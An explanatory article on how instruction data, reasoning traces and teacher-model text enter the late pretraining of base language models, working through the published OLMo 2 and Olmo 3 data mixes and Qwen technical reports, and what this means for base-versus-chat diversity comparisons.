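# Instruction and Synthetic Data in the Late Pretraining of Base Language Models, and What It Does to Comparisons of Diversity

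## What a base checkpoint is and how late pretraining works

A base model is a language model that a developer has trained to continue text but has not yet trained to behave as an assistant. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and a checkpoint is a copy of those weights from one moment in training. When a developer publishes a checkpoint labelled "base", researchers can compare it with the chat version to see the effects of alignment, the later training towards helpful and acceptable behaviour. Whether that comparison works depends a good deal on the last few per cent of base training, which many developers now fill with text rather like alignment data.

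### Next-token prediction and the order of the stages

Pretraining repeats one exercise trillions of times. The model receives a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token that actually came next and computes a loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

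Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\theta$ stands for the weights and $N$ is the number of tokens. A true token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. The program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to more text. The calculation is the same for a recipe page, a Python file or a question followed by a polite answer, so a model that trains on enough questions with answers gets better at continuing a question with an answer.

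A current open model goes through six training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all six for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family. The models first go through general pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-training on 100 billion tokens that lean towards mathematics, code and question answering. The third stage, long-context training, uses 50 or 100 billion tokens depending on model size and extends the maximum input to about 65,000 tokens. The institute releases the result of these three stages as Olmo 3 Base. Post-training then starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, followed by preference training on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for its own answers.

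The late stages of base training are short. For the 32-billion-parameter model, base training took about 47 days, including a day and a half of mid-training and about one day of long-context training. The proportions were similar a generation earlier. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that general pretraining took 90 to 95 per cent of the computation in base training. Ettinger and colleagues say they included instruction data and reasoning traces in mid-training to prepare the model for post-training.

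Late pretraining differs from SFT less than the names suggest. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study that retrains a small OLMo 2 model from the end of general pretraining, lists the objective of each stage. Mid-training uses the ordinary loss described above, and SFT uses the same loss but counts only the tokens of the assistant's response. The objective changes more in the later stages, where preference training compares whole responses and reinforcement learning scores them. It seems fair to infer that late pretraining can teach some of what SFT teaches, since both train the model by imitation, but that it has no direct counterpart to preference training or reinforcement learning. It might still pass on some of their effects indirectly, if the teacher model that wrote the late data had itself been through those stages.

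### The learning rate and its decay

Each training step changes the weights by a small amount, roughly

$$\theta_{s+1} = \theta_s - \eta_s\, g_s$$

where $g_s$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest on the current batch of text, and $\eta_s$ is the learning rate. A batch is a tiny sample, so part of every gradient is noise. A high rate covers ground quickly but keeps the weights jittering; a low rate averages the noise out and lets them settle. Developers therefore start high and finish low. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, describe the common schedule as a short warmup followed by a cosine-shaped decline to a tenth of the peak, and report that a straight line down to zero does better when the peak rate is well chosen. Annealing is the name for bringing the rate down towards zero at the end of a stage, often with a change of data at the same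 time.

A cosine schedule has an awkward property: the developer must fix the length of the run in advance. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, a report on two small models from Tsinghua University and the company Modelbest, found that the lowest loss always came when the cosine reached its minimum exactly at the end of training. Their alternative was the warmup-stable-decay schedule, or WSD:

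$$\eta(s)=\begin{cases}\eta_{\max}\, s/W & s<W\\ \eta_{\max} & W\le s<T\\ \eta_{\max}\, f(s-T) & s\ge T\end{cases}$$

The learning rate climbs for $W$ steps, stays flat until step $T$, and then falls along a decreasing function $f$. In tests, the loss declined slowly while the rate was flat and then dropped sharply once the decay began, ending at or below the loss reached with a cosine schedule. Decaying over about 10 per cent of the tokens was enough, but 2.5 per cent was too little. The weights moved a lot during the flat stretch and much less during the decay, even though the loss fell fastest during the decay.

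This schedule lets a developer decay the learning rate, look at the result, then return to the checkpoint from before the decay and continue training. The developer therefore has a saved checkpoint trained on none of the late data, which others could use as an earlier baseline if the developer publishes it.

### Why developers save their best data for the decay

Because the loss drops suddenly during the decay, Hu and colleagues concluded that good data should go there, where it can pull the model towards the kind of text users will ask for. High-quality data is also scarce, and spreading a small set over a run with no fixed end would mean repeating it many times. So they trained on bulk text during the flat stretch and mixed SFT data into the decay. The SFT data included public dialogue and instruction sets such as UltraChat and SlimOrca, as well as their own collection of school questions.

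They also tested the idea on two copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model, both starting from the same flat-stretch checkpoint. One copy went through the decay on ordinary pretraining data and the other on the enriched mix, and both then had the same 4 billion tokens of SFT. The enriched copy scored 42.3 against 27.7 on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and 50.9 against 44.6 on MMLU (general knowledge), but the two scored about the same on the harder MATH problems. They then used the 1.2-billion-parameter model to check whether more SFT would produce the same gains. Doubling SFT from 6 to 12 billion tokens left MMLU at 47.9, while the enriched decay raised it to 49.6. However, the enriched decay lowered GSM8K from 34.2 to 31.8.

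This is decent evidence that training on this data during the decay phase has an effect that extra SFT does not. It is weaker evidence about instruction data in particular, because the enriched mix also contained better unlabelled text and no run tested the two separately.

Other schedules from 2024 closely resembled WSD. Hu and colleagues say the most similar was that of DeepSeek LLM, an early 2024 model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, whose learning rate fell in several abrupt steps. They are comparing schedules, so we can't infer what data DeepSeek used as the rate fell. The *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024) describes another multi-stage schedule, which ended with a linear cooldown to zero over roughly 670 billion tokens.

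Later work has complicated the rule that the best data belongs at the very end. There is a tension in it, which Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, make visible with a formula. Under AdamW, the standard training algorithm, the final weights are a weighted average of all the updates made along the way, and update $i$ enters that average with weight

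$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

where $T$ is now the total number of steps and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, a setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The product is the erosion of an update by everything that comes after it, which favours late data. But the factor $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at the moment of the update, and at the end of a decay that is close to zero. At a constant rate the last updates count most. With a rate that falls to zero they count for almost nothing, and the sweet spot lies somewhat earlier.

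To test this, they trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens and placed a 5-billion-token block of code-heavy text in a different tenth of the run each time. When the learning rate dropped abruptly at 70 per cent of training, the block worked best when placed before the drop. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) also found that the effect of late data depended on the learning rate schedule. Raising the share of curated data over the last 10 per cent of training gave the best score of four configurations under WSD. Under a cosine schedule, where the rate was already low when the new data arrived, the same change scored slightly below the plain run. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, found that sorting data from worst to best clearly beat random order at a constant rate, but that the advantage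 shrank under ordinary decay.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) is the fullest study of this question, with more than 250 runs on small models. Introducing the special data early and mixing it with web text worked better when the learning rate declined throughout the continued run, while saving it all for the end worked better when the rate was constant. The best results came from introducing the special data while the rate was still high and decaying the rate only over the last 10 to 40 per cent of the remaining time, a pattern that held in all 19 sweeps. The special data was mostly mathematical web text and results were measured by loss on that same data, so the exact percentages may not carry over to instructions or dialogue.

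Some researchers favor pretraining without learning rate decay. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that models with 1 and 8 billion parameters performed better after SFT if their learning rate stayed constant until the end of pretraining.

The number of late tokens is a poor guide to their influence on a base checkpoint. Training on fifty billion tokens at a high learning rate affects the model differently from training on the same fifty billion at the tail of a cosine schedule, when the learning rate is low.

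### The kinds of late data

*Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, a survey by Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), lists filtered web pages, code, mathematics, synthetic textbooks and long documents among the data used late in pretraining. Four kinds of late data matter most for a comparison with chat models, because they resemble post-training data or because another model often helped write them. The examples below are invented, and all start from the same forum post: "kettle gone white inside again, its the hard water round here, bit of vinegar sorts it".

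| Kind of late data | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Rewritten web text | "Hard water leaves a white mineral deposit inside kettles. Household vinegar dissolves it." |
| Question-answer pair | "What removes limescale from a kettle? A mild acid, such as vinegar." |
| Instruction data | A request, "Write my flatmates a one-line note about the kettle", and then the note: "Could whoever is in on Sunday please run some vinegar through the kettle?" |
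| Reasoning trace | "The kettle holds 1.5 litres and the mix is one part vinegar to two parts water. That is three equal parts, so one part is 0.5 litres. Check: 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5. The answer is half a litre of vinegar." |

These categories overlap, since a question-answer pair is the simplest form of instruction data and a reasoning trace usually starts from a question too. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note this overlap in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*. They also describe how a teacher model can produce such text by writing it from a prompt, extracting questions and answers from existing web pages and cleaning them up, or turning old mathematics problems into new ones over several rounds.

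Format and authorship are therefore worth distinguishing. A help-forum thread has the format of instruction data, but people wrote all of it. The rewritten kettle post contains no request, but its wording comes from a teacher model. If late data does affect output diversity, format and authorship could affect it in different ways. The model might learn from the format to answer, and from a teacher's prose to answer the way the teacher does.

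### "Mid-training" has no agreed definition

Tu and colleagues define mid-training as a stage between pretraining and post-training that keeps the next-token objective and some general data, and adds curated material, often including instructions. Mo and colleagues define it as a set of "annealing-style phases" that improve the data, adjust the learning rate and extend the context length. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition and define it broadly as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually with more specialised data mixed into general data.

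These definitions classify some training runs differently. Liu and colleagues do not require the phase to come late or the learning rate to be near the end of its schedule. In their experiments, they add the code mix at step 6,000 of about 61,000, which few people would call annealing. They also classify a complete switch to specialised data as continued pretraining rather than mid-training, whereas *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* treats it as the usual form of mid-training. Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, calls the boundary between the two practices "somewhat blurry" and draws it mostly by who is doing the training: mid-training is a planned stage of the original run, while continued pretraining often starts from someone else's finished model.

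Sources also classify long-context training differently. Both surveys count it as part of mid-training, but Ettinger and colleagues list it as a separate stage. *ArchSpace* (2026), which trains on the Olmo 3 long-context data, calls the result "long-context mid-training". Even decay and mid-training can be separate stages. According to OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5 1B* model card, base training consists of a stable phase and a decay phase, and mid-training comes after both. The card labels the released base checkpoint "pre-training only", which leaves it unclear whether the checkpoint includes mid-training.

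The word "base" is also unreliable. Hu and colleagues counted SFT among the three training stages of the original MiniCPM "base model". A label isn't enough to establish what a checkpoint has trained on. One needs the data list for each stage and must know when in the sequence the developer saved the published weights.

### The problem for studies of output diversity

Researchers measure output diversity by sampling a model many times on the same prompt and checking how much its answers differ. To find out how alignment affects diversity, they commonly compare the released base checkpoint with the chat model. If the base checkpoint has already trained on instructions, reasoning traces or a teacher model's prose, it may already show some of the effects of assistant-style training. If that late data narrowed its answers, the gap between base and chat would understate the total effect of assistant-style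 training, and any sameness in the base model's answers would seem to come from web text when some of it came from the late data. Late data might also leave diversity unchanged, or even increase it on some prompts, and comparing the two models alone cannot show which of these happened.

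## Reading a fully published recipe: OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models along with the weights, so anyone can add up what a base checkpoint trained on. Few developers allow this. In *OLMo-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) looked for models with open data from pretraining, mid-training and post-training, and found two: OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. They also tested 18 methods for inferring from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given text. Even the best averaged an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A published data list, if read correctly, is much stronger evidence than these methods provide.

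### OLMo 2 and Dolmino Mix 1124

OLMo 2's mid-training data is called Dolmino Mix 1124. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes it in two tables that are easy to confuse. The first gives the full size of each source, 843 billion tokens in all, but no model trained on that amount. The second gives the make-up of the samples the developers drew from it, which contain roughly 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens.

| Source | Full size (billions of tokens) | Share of 50B sample | Share of 100B sample | Share of 300B sample |
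|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 752 | 47.2% | 50.2% | 51.9% |
| FLAN instruction data | 17.0 | 16.6% | 16.7% | 11.3% |
| Mathematics set | 10.7 | 20.8% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Academic papers | 58.6 | 5.85% | 9.52% | 19.4% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 | 7.11% | 3.57% | 4.86% |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 1.26 | 2.45% | 2.47% | 1.68% |

FLAN makes up 2 per cent of the full collection but 16.6 per cent of the smallest sample. A reader who saw only the first table would underestimate how much instruction data OLMo 2 trained on.

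FLAN is an older kind of instruction data. Its compilers fitted questions and answers from existing benchmark datasets into templates, so it reads more like an exam than a chat. The Stack Exchange data is similar and consists of questions and answers written by people. The developers kept only questions with an accepted answer and a minimum number of votes, then joined each question to its answer with blank lines. Together, FLAN and Stack Exchange make up 19 per cent of the 50-billion-token sample.

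The mathematics set is more than 99 per cent synthetic. The largest part, 6.48 billion tokens, began as 11 million invented school problems with solutions in Python. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, rewrote them as prose. One of the prompts was to write a conversation between two students. Another 3.87 billion tokens are synthetic textbooks that others had already put online. GPT-4o, from OpenAI, wrote 0.23 billion tokens of problems and solutions, each from the viewpoint of an assigned persona. The small remainder includes GSM8K training questions with the numbers changed.

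A row labelled "synthetic math" can therefore contain a lot of dialogue, and the wording of the data matters. In short trial runs, training on the school problems with their Python solutions still included lowered a GSM8K development score from 28.5 to 25.0. Training on the rewritten version raised it to 65.5, although that run was about twice as long.

The second table also records how much of each source went into each sample, with 200 per cent meaning two passes. FLAN went in at half, one and two passes, or 8.5, 17 and 34 billion tokens, and those amounts fit the stated shares. The mathematics row doesn't fit. Four passes over 10.7 billion tokens would be 42.8 billion, or about 14 per cent of the largest sample, but the stated share is 10.8 per cent, which is about 32 billion tokens, or three passes. The mismatch is smaller in the middle sample, where the number of passes gives 21.4 billion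 tokens and the share gives 17.5 billion. The instruction count is unaffected, but even a very open recipe can contain an error of about 10 billion tokens.

The samples used depend on the model's size. The released 7-billion-parameter checkpoint is the average of three runs on the 50-billion-token sample, each with the data in a different order. The 13- and 32-billion-parameter checkpoints each average three runs on the 100-billion-token sample and one run on the largest sample. For each of these two, three of the four runs therefore trained on 17 billion tokens of FLAN and the fourth on 34 billion, so no single number describes the FLAN exposure of the published weights.

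The learning rate matters too, as the previous section explained. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the developers stopped a 5-trillion-token cosine schedule at 4 trillion tokens, when the rate was, by the cosine formula, about a fifth of its peak. The rate then fell linearly to zero during mid-training, so training on FLAN examples began while it was still substantial.

### Adding up the Olmo 3 table

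Olmo 3's mid-training data is a new collection called Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix. Ettinger and colleagues list the pool of 2.19 trillion tokens and the mix of 99.95 billion that they trained on in the same table, so it is again easy to read the wrong column. For example, one set of synthetic question-answer pairs, from the Nemotron collection, has 487 billion tokens in the pool and 5 billion in the mix. The following figures are all for the mix.

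| Type | Rows (billions of tokens) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, synthetic | TinyMATH Mind 0.898; TinyMATH PoT 0.241; CraneMath 5.62; MegaMatt 1.73; Dolmino Math 10.7 | 19.19 |
| Python, synthetic | CraneCode 10.0 | 10.00 |
| Question answering, synthetic | Reddit To Flashcards 5.90; Wiki To RCQA 3.0; Nemotron Synth QA 5.0 | 13.90 |
| Reasoning traces, synthetic | Math Meta-Reasoning 0.381; Code Meta-Reasoning 0.459; Program-Verifiable 0.159; OMR Rewrite 0.850; QwQ 1.87; General Reasoning Mix 1.87; Gemini 0.246; Llama Nemotron 1.25; OpenThoughts2 1.25 | 8.34 |
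| Instruction data, synthetic | Tülu 3 SFT 1.1; Flan 5.0 | 6.10 |
| Code | StackEdu 10.0 | 10.00 |
| Scientific PDFs | High-quality subset 4.99 | 4.99 |
| Web pages | STEM-Heavy Crawl 4.99; Common Crawl, high-quality subset 22.4 | 27.39 |

The five synthetic groups add up to

$$19.19 + 10.00 + 13.90 + 8.34 + 6.10 = 57.53$$

or about 57.5 billion tokens, well over half the mix. The remaining groups bring the total to 99.91 billion, and rounding accounts for the small gap from the published figure.

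Most of the math data predates Olmo 3. Dolmino Math is the OLMo 2 set described above, with extra filtering to remove benchmark questions. CraneMath and MegaMatt consist of math web pages that a model rewrote. For TinyMATH, the team generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark, then produced Python solutions and two styles of conversational discussion for them. That should give 750,000 new problems, which is consistent with the published counts of 729,000 code solutions and 1.42 million discussions.

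CraneCode contains real Python files that a model rewrote twice, first for style and then to improve the code itself. The question-answering data also starts from human text. Reddit To Flashcards turns posts and comments from academic forums into multiple-choice questions in seven formats, and Wiki To RCQA asks reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. The team took only the question-answer pairs from Nemotron. They tried its other synthetic subsets, such as extracted knowledge and condensed text, but dropped them because they did worse than natural web text.

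Ettinger and colleagues built the first three trace rows themselves. For the two meta-reasoning rows, they annotated existing problems with their difficulty, solution approaches and common pitfalls. A teacher model then worked through tasks such as reconstructing a problem from its answer or debugging a program. For the program-verifiable row, the team generated puzzles whose answers a Python program can check, and discarded traces that ended in a wrong answer. The other six rows reuse or edit existing traces.

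The table labels FLAN as synthetic, but its text comes from templates around benchmark items. If "synthetic" means that a language model wrote or rewrote the text, FLAN should be subtracted, which leaves about 52.5 billion tokens. For a study of format, one should keep FLAN in the count and probably add the 13.9 billion tokens of question-answer pairs. Instruction data, traces and question-answer pairs together come to 28.3 billion tokens. I would not give a single "synthetic share" for Olmo 3 without saying what it counts.

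The proportions also depend on whether we count tokens or documents. Reddit To Flashcards accounts for 5.9 per cent of the tokens but 101 million of the 236 million documents, because a flashcard averages fewer than 60 tokens while a QwQ trace averages more than 4,600. By document count, about 61 per cent of the mix is question-answer pairs or instruction data. Documents may be the better unit if the model learns when to start answering from how often answers begin in its training data, but tokens are probably better if it learns a teacher's prose style.

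The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for OLMo training data and reports 34 billion tokens of material first used in OLMo 2's mid-training. The developers' figures for FLAN, Stack Exchange and mathematics add up to 29 billion. Both counts cover the same 81 million documents, but the search tool uses Llama 2's tokenizer, which splits the text into about 17 per cent more tokens. Comparing token counts across model families therefore requires checking that the tokenizers match.

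### The long-context stage repeats the mid-training mix

Much of the mid-training data is used again in long-context training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that stage has 50 billion tokens, of which 33 billion, or 66 per cent, come from the mid-training mix. Another 8.9 billion are long scientific papers, and the remaining 8 billion are papers into which the team inserted synthetic tasks written by OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, the institute's earlier chat model.

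Some of these tasks involve counting how many times a word occurs in a passage. Others rework snippets about a term into one of twelve forms, including a school quiz, a debate, a dinner party and a professor-student dialogue. The 8 billion tokens include the papers around the tasks, so the model-written part must be smaller. The larger Olmo 3 model uses 100 billion tokens in the same proportions.

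Ettinger and colleagues chose the split to protect the model's ordinary abilities. In a short trial, a mix with two thirds long documents lowered scores on a set of base benchmarks by 2.5 points, while a mix with one third lowered them by 0.8. That choice also brought back the instruction data as a side effect.

Assuming that the reused part kept the proportions of the full mix, the exposure to instruction data and traces works out as follows.

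| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| General pretraining | 5,930 billion | 5,500 billion |
| Instruction data and traces in mid-training | 14.4 billion | 14.4 billion |
| The same in long-context training | 4.8 billion | 9.5 billion |
| Share of all base training | 0.32% | 0.42% |
| Share of mid-training and long-context training | 12.8% | 12.0% |

(The larger model had two parallel mid-training runs, which the team averaged; the figures follow one of them.)

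The instruction data and traces make up less than 0.5 per cent of all training tokens, but roughly one in eight of the last 150 or 200 billion. A paper that gives only the first figure makes the exposure sound negligible. A short late stage can have a large effect on benchmark scores. Mid-training accounted for under 2 per cent of the tokens, yet the 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during it. That gain came from the whole mix and the falling learning rate, and most of it may have nothing to do with instructions.

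### The teacher models

The next table lists the identifiable teacher models for the Olmo 3 base model, including those used for the OLMo 2 mathematics set. Token counts are for the mid-training mix, except in the last row.

| Teacher | What it wrote or rewrote | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Mathematical web pages (CraneMath, MegaMatt) | 7.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | School problems as explanations and dialogues (in Dolmino Math) | about 6.5 |
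| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Questions and answers on Wikipedia passages | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | Persona-based mathematics problems and solutions (in Dolmino Math) | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Multiple-choice questions from Reddit posts | 5.9 |
| GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | Meta-reasoning and program-verifiable traces | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Edited versions of existing mathematics traces | 0.85 |
| QwQ | Reasoning traces | 1.87 |
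| Llama-Nemotron | Reasoning traces | 1.25 |
| Gemini | Reasoning traces | 0.25 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | Tasks inserted into long papers | part of 8 |

The attributions to QwQ, Llama-Nemotron and Gemini are weaker than the others because they rest on row names. A row name might refer to the collection the traces came from, which could include traces from several models. The edited mathematics traces are also hard to attribute. GPT-4.1 tidied their wording and layout but was instructed to keep all the original reasoning, which came from another author.

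The descriptions accompanying the table don't name a teacher model for about 24 billion tokens. CraneCode accounts for the most, at 10 billion, followed by the Nemotron questions and the synthetic textbooks. The next place to look would be the institute's data repository, which has descriptions and replication material for the institute's own new datasets.

Even so, the named part is concentrated in a few sources. Models from the Qwen family, which includes QwQ, account for about 18.7 billion tokens, nearly a fifth of the mid-training mix. OpenAI models account for about 8 billion. Licensing explains some of Qwen's share. The team had good results from an existing set of mathematical pages rewritten by Llama models, but its licence carried restrictions, so they ran the same prompt through Qwen3 instead and called the result CraneMath. Licence terms may therefore affect which model's phrasing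 a base model picks up.

Shared teachers could also help explain why different models converge. Every teacher here whose origin is clear had already gone through post-training.

### Post-training data inside the base model

Tülu 3 SFT, a small row in the Olmo 3 table, contains data from the institute's earlier post-training recipe, Tülu 3. OLMo 2 Instruct, the chat version of OLMo 2, got its supervised fine-tuning from a version of this data with about 939,000 prompts. The Olmo 3 row is larger, at 1.45 million documents, because Ettinger and colleagues used an expanded set that includes examples that were created for Tülu 3 and then filtered out. A base checkpoint of Olmo 3 has therefore trained on the same kind of examples that turned OLMo 2 models into assistants, and on more of them.

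The Tülu 3 data might give the model some quite specific habits. While preparing later OLMo 2 models, the developers noticed that examples mentioning a knowledge cutoff date were associated with invented cutoff dates and with answers that opened "As an AI language model". They filtered those examples out of the SFT data for two model sizes. The Olmo 3 team mentions using the expanded Tülu 3 set and changing its formatting for mid-training, but doesn't mention such a filter. If Olmo 3 Base ever introduces itself as an AI, the Tülu 3 data is an obvious possible cause.

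The post-training data for Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, also builds on Tülu 3, among other open datasets, and its SFT part contains long synthetic reasoning traces. So Olmo 3 Base and Olmo 3 Think have both trained on traces, and both have some connection to Tülu 3. Researchers comparing the two should search the post-training data for the teachers in the table above, starting with QwQ, which has the largest trace row that names a single model. If a teacher generated data for both stages, the base model had begun to imitate it before SFT started.

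The team also chose its mid-training mix partly by how well models performed after SFT. They tested five rounds of candidate mixes, training a model on each, applying SFT and measuring the result. The average score after SFT rose from 35.2 in the first round to 37.3 in the last. They kept the instruction data and traces after comparing mixes with and without them, because the full mix did better, including on base benchmarks.

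### Why the base model shows no chat formatting

Despite all this chat data, Olmo 3 Base doesn't produce chat formatting, because the team removed the formatting from the data for a practical reason.

A chat template usually relies on special tokens, which are vocabulary entries used only to mark where a turn begins and ends. Ettinger and colleagues ran short annealing trials on the Tülu 3 data in different formats and tested the resulting models on GSM8K and on CruxEval, a benchmark in which a model predicts the inputs and outputs of code.

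| Format of the chat data | GSM8K | CruxEval |
|---|---|---|
| No chat template | 49.43 | 32.89 |
| Template with special tokens | 0 | 18.91 |
| Template in ordinary text | 46.02 | 29.65 |

The model had started to put the special tokens into its answers, and the zero mostly reflects the scoring program's failure to extract those answers rather than a loss of arithmetic ability. The version with ordinary words in place of the tokens lost only about three points. The team concluded that the problem came from introducing tokens that were absent from pretraining, and that the template itself was fairly harmless. They eventually removed both the template and the tokens and separated the messages with blank lines.

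In the final data, a conversation is therefore a request, a blank line and an answer, with nothing to mark who is speaking. The base model still learns to answer requests, but it doesn't learn to produce turn markers. Looking for stray turn markers in a base model's output, as some people do, is thus not a reliable way to check whether it has seen chat data. Olmo 3 Base would show none, even though it was trained on more than a million chat examples.

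### What the recipe leaves open

With a full data list, researchers can search the training data for a particular phrase, and Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace to do this. The tool finds the longest stretches of a model's response that occur word for word in the training data, favours those with rare words, and displays the matching documents within about five seconds. It covers every training stage, so a user can see whether a phrase appears in the mid-training mix, in ordinary web pages or in both. In one of their examples, a calculation step in a competition problem exactly matched a document in the post-training data. They warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output. The method would also miss a borrowed idea expressed in new words, which is an important limitation for studying convergence.

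The bigger uncertainty is in the rows not marked as synthetic. Olmo 3's general pretraining data includes 4.51 trillion tokens of web pages from crawls that run to the end of December 2024, and people had been posting model-written text online in the two years since ChatGPT's release. The filters that Ettinger and colleagues describe remove spam, adult content, repetition, duplicates and non-English pages, but none of them targets text written by language models. The STEM-Heavy Crawl in the mid-training mix includes pages collected up to June 2025.

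Nobody knows how much model-written text got in this way, but it would not take much to matter. The instruction data and traces in mid-training come to 14.4 billion tokens, and the same amount of model-written web text would be only 0.32 per cent of the crawl. The model would have seen most of that web text earlier, at a higher learning rate and scattered among human writing, so its effect could be quite different from that of the mid-training data. Ettinger and colleagues say they reserved instruction data and traces for the later stages, so a Stage-1 checkpoint from this family has not been deliberately trained on them, but it may have been trained on text written by chat models.

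The selection of web pages also favours assistant-like text. The team scored pages for quality with a classifier whose positive examples came from instruction data, Reddit explanations for beginners and two collections of chat conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. Its negative examples were ordinary web text, so a high score means, roughly, that a page resembles a helpful answer. In general pretraining, the best-scoring pages could appear up to seven times, and the Common Crawl pages in mid-training all came from the top tenth. OLMo 2 used a similar classifier and a second one trained on quality ratings by Llama 3 70B Instruct. People may have written every word on these pages, but the pages were selected partly for their resemblance to assistant prose, and a web-only anneal on them would inherit that bias.

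## Reading partly published recipes: Qwen, Llama and others

Most developers of open models publish their weights and a technical report, but no list of training data with token counts. The reports describe the late stages of pretraining in a few sentences, and readers have to judge how much those sentences establish. Some developers give amounts, some name instruction data without saying how much they used, and others mention only "high-quality" sources. Sorting these statements into grades helps readers avoid treating a vague sentence as a measurement, or a failure to mention instruction data as evidence that none was used.

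### Five grades of disclosure

| Grade | What the developer has published | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Stated with amounts | Names instruction data and gives a token count, or a share of a known total | The exposure can be estimated |
| Stated without amounts | Names instruction data but gives no number | The checkpoint has trained on some; nobody outside knows how much |
| Implied | Doesn't name it, but other statements make it likely | Probably present, as an inference |
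| Denied | States that it left the data out | Absent, within the exact scope of the statement |
| Not mentioned | Nothing either way | Nothing |

Olmo 3 clearly belongs in the first grade because Ettinger and colleagues give a token count for each instruction dataset in the mid-training mix.

Each grade covers one kind of data in one training stage. Instruction data and synthetic data need separate grades because a developer may count one and leave out the other. Grades describe the document rather than the model, so if two developers trained on identical data, the one that disclosed more would get the better grade.

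The amount of data in a recipe is the number of tokens the model trained on. Developers often report how many tokens they generated or collected, and that number can be very different, as it was for the Nemotron question-answer pairs in Olmo 3's pool.

Developers' denials are best read literally. A developer that says it used no model-written text in pretraining may still have used instruction data written by people. If it treats mid-training as a separate stage, the denial may not cover that stage.

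"Not mentioned" doesn't mean "not used", because developers leave things out of technical reports for lack of space or to keep an advantage over competitors. A reader can also miss something the report does mention, since the relevant sentence may be the last one in a long paragraph about something else, as it is in the Qwen2 report. Searching the document for "instruction", "SFT", "question", "synthetic" and "anneal", and then reading the data section and the section on training stages in full, helps avoid this mistake.

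### Qwen and Qwen2 both had instruction data in pretraining

Alibaba's Qwen models have had instruction data in pretraining since the first release. In *Qwen Technical Report*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) say they added high-quality instruction data to pretraining, citing earlier findings that multi-task instructions improve a model's performance when it is given few or no examples of a task. They removed any instruction example that shared a run of 13 consecutive words or tokens (a 13-gram) with the test sets they used.

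That filter protects benchmark scores but doesn't change the format of the data, so we can't infer from it whether the model learned to answer requests. Bai and colleagues applied it only to the tasks they reported, because they considered it unfeasible to repeat the check for every possible task.

The Qwen Technical Report describes a pretraining dataset of up to 3 trillion tokens, but it doesn't state how much of that was instruction data or when in the run it was added. If the team spread the instruction data through the whole run, every checkpoint would have trained on some of it, so researchers could not avoid it by using an earlier one.

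*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the base models in its introduction as "pre-trained but unaligned to human preferences". It later says that, as with previous Qwen models, pretraining included high-quality multi-task instruction data, this time to improve instruction following and in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Both statements can be true, since a model can train on instructions without any preference training. But someone who read only the introduction would probably assume Qwen2's base checkpoints had never seen assistant-style data.

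The mention of previous models loosely extends the disclosure to Qwen1.5, the release in between. The Qwen2 report doesn't give an amount either. Most of the dense Qwen2 models trained on 7 trillion tokens, but the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on a 12-trillion-token set with a lower quality threshold. If the smallest model's output were more diverse than that of the larger ones, either its data or its size could be the reason.

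### Qwen2.5 names the teachers but not the instructions

The pretraining section of *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) no longer mentions instruction data. It does say that two chat models from the previous generation, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, wrote synthetic text, particularly on mathematics, code and general knowledge. The team also added the training data of two specialised models, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder, and the full dataset grew from 7 to 18 trillion tokens.

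"Implied" seems the right grade for instruction data in Qwen2.5. The two preceding reports stated that it was used, and the next report names instructions again. The Qwen2.5 section lists improvements over Qwen2, so an unchanged practice would not naturally appear there. Still, the team might have dropped instruction data for one generation, so a study that relied on its presence in Qwen2.5 would need behavioural evidence, which a later section covers.

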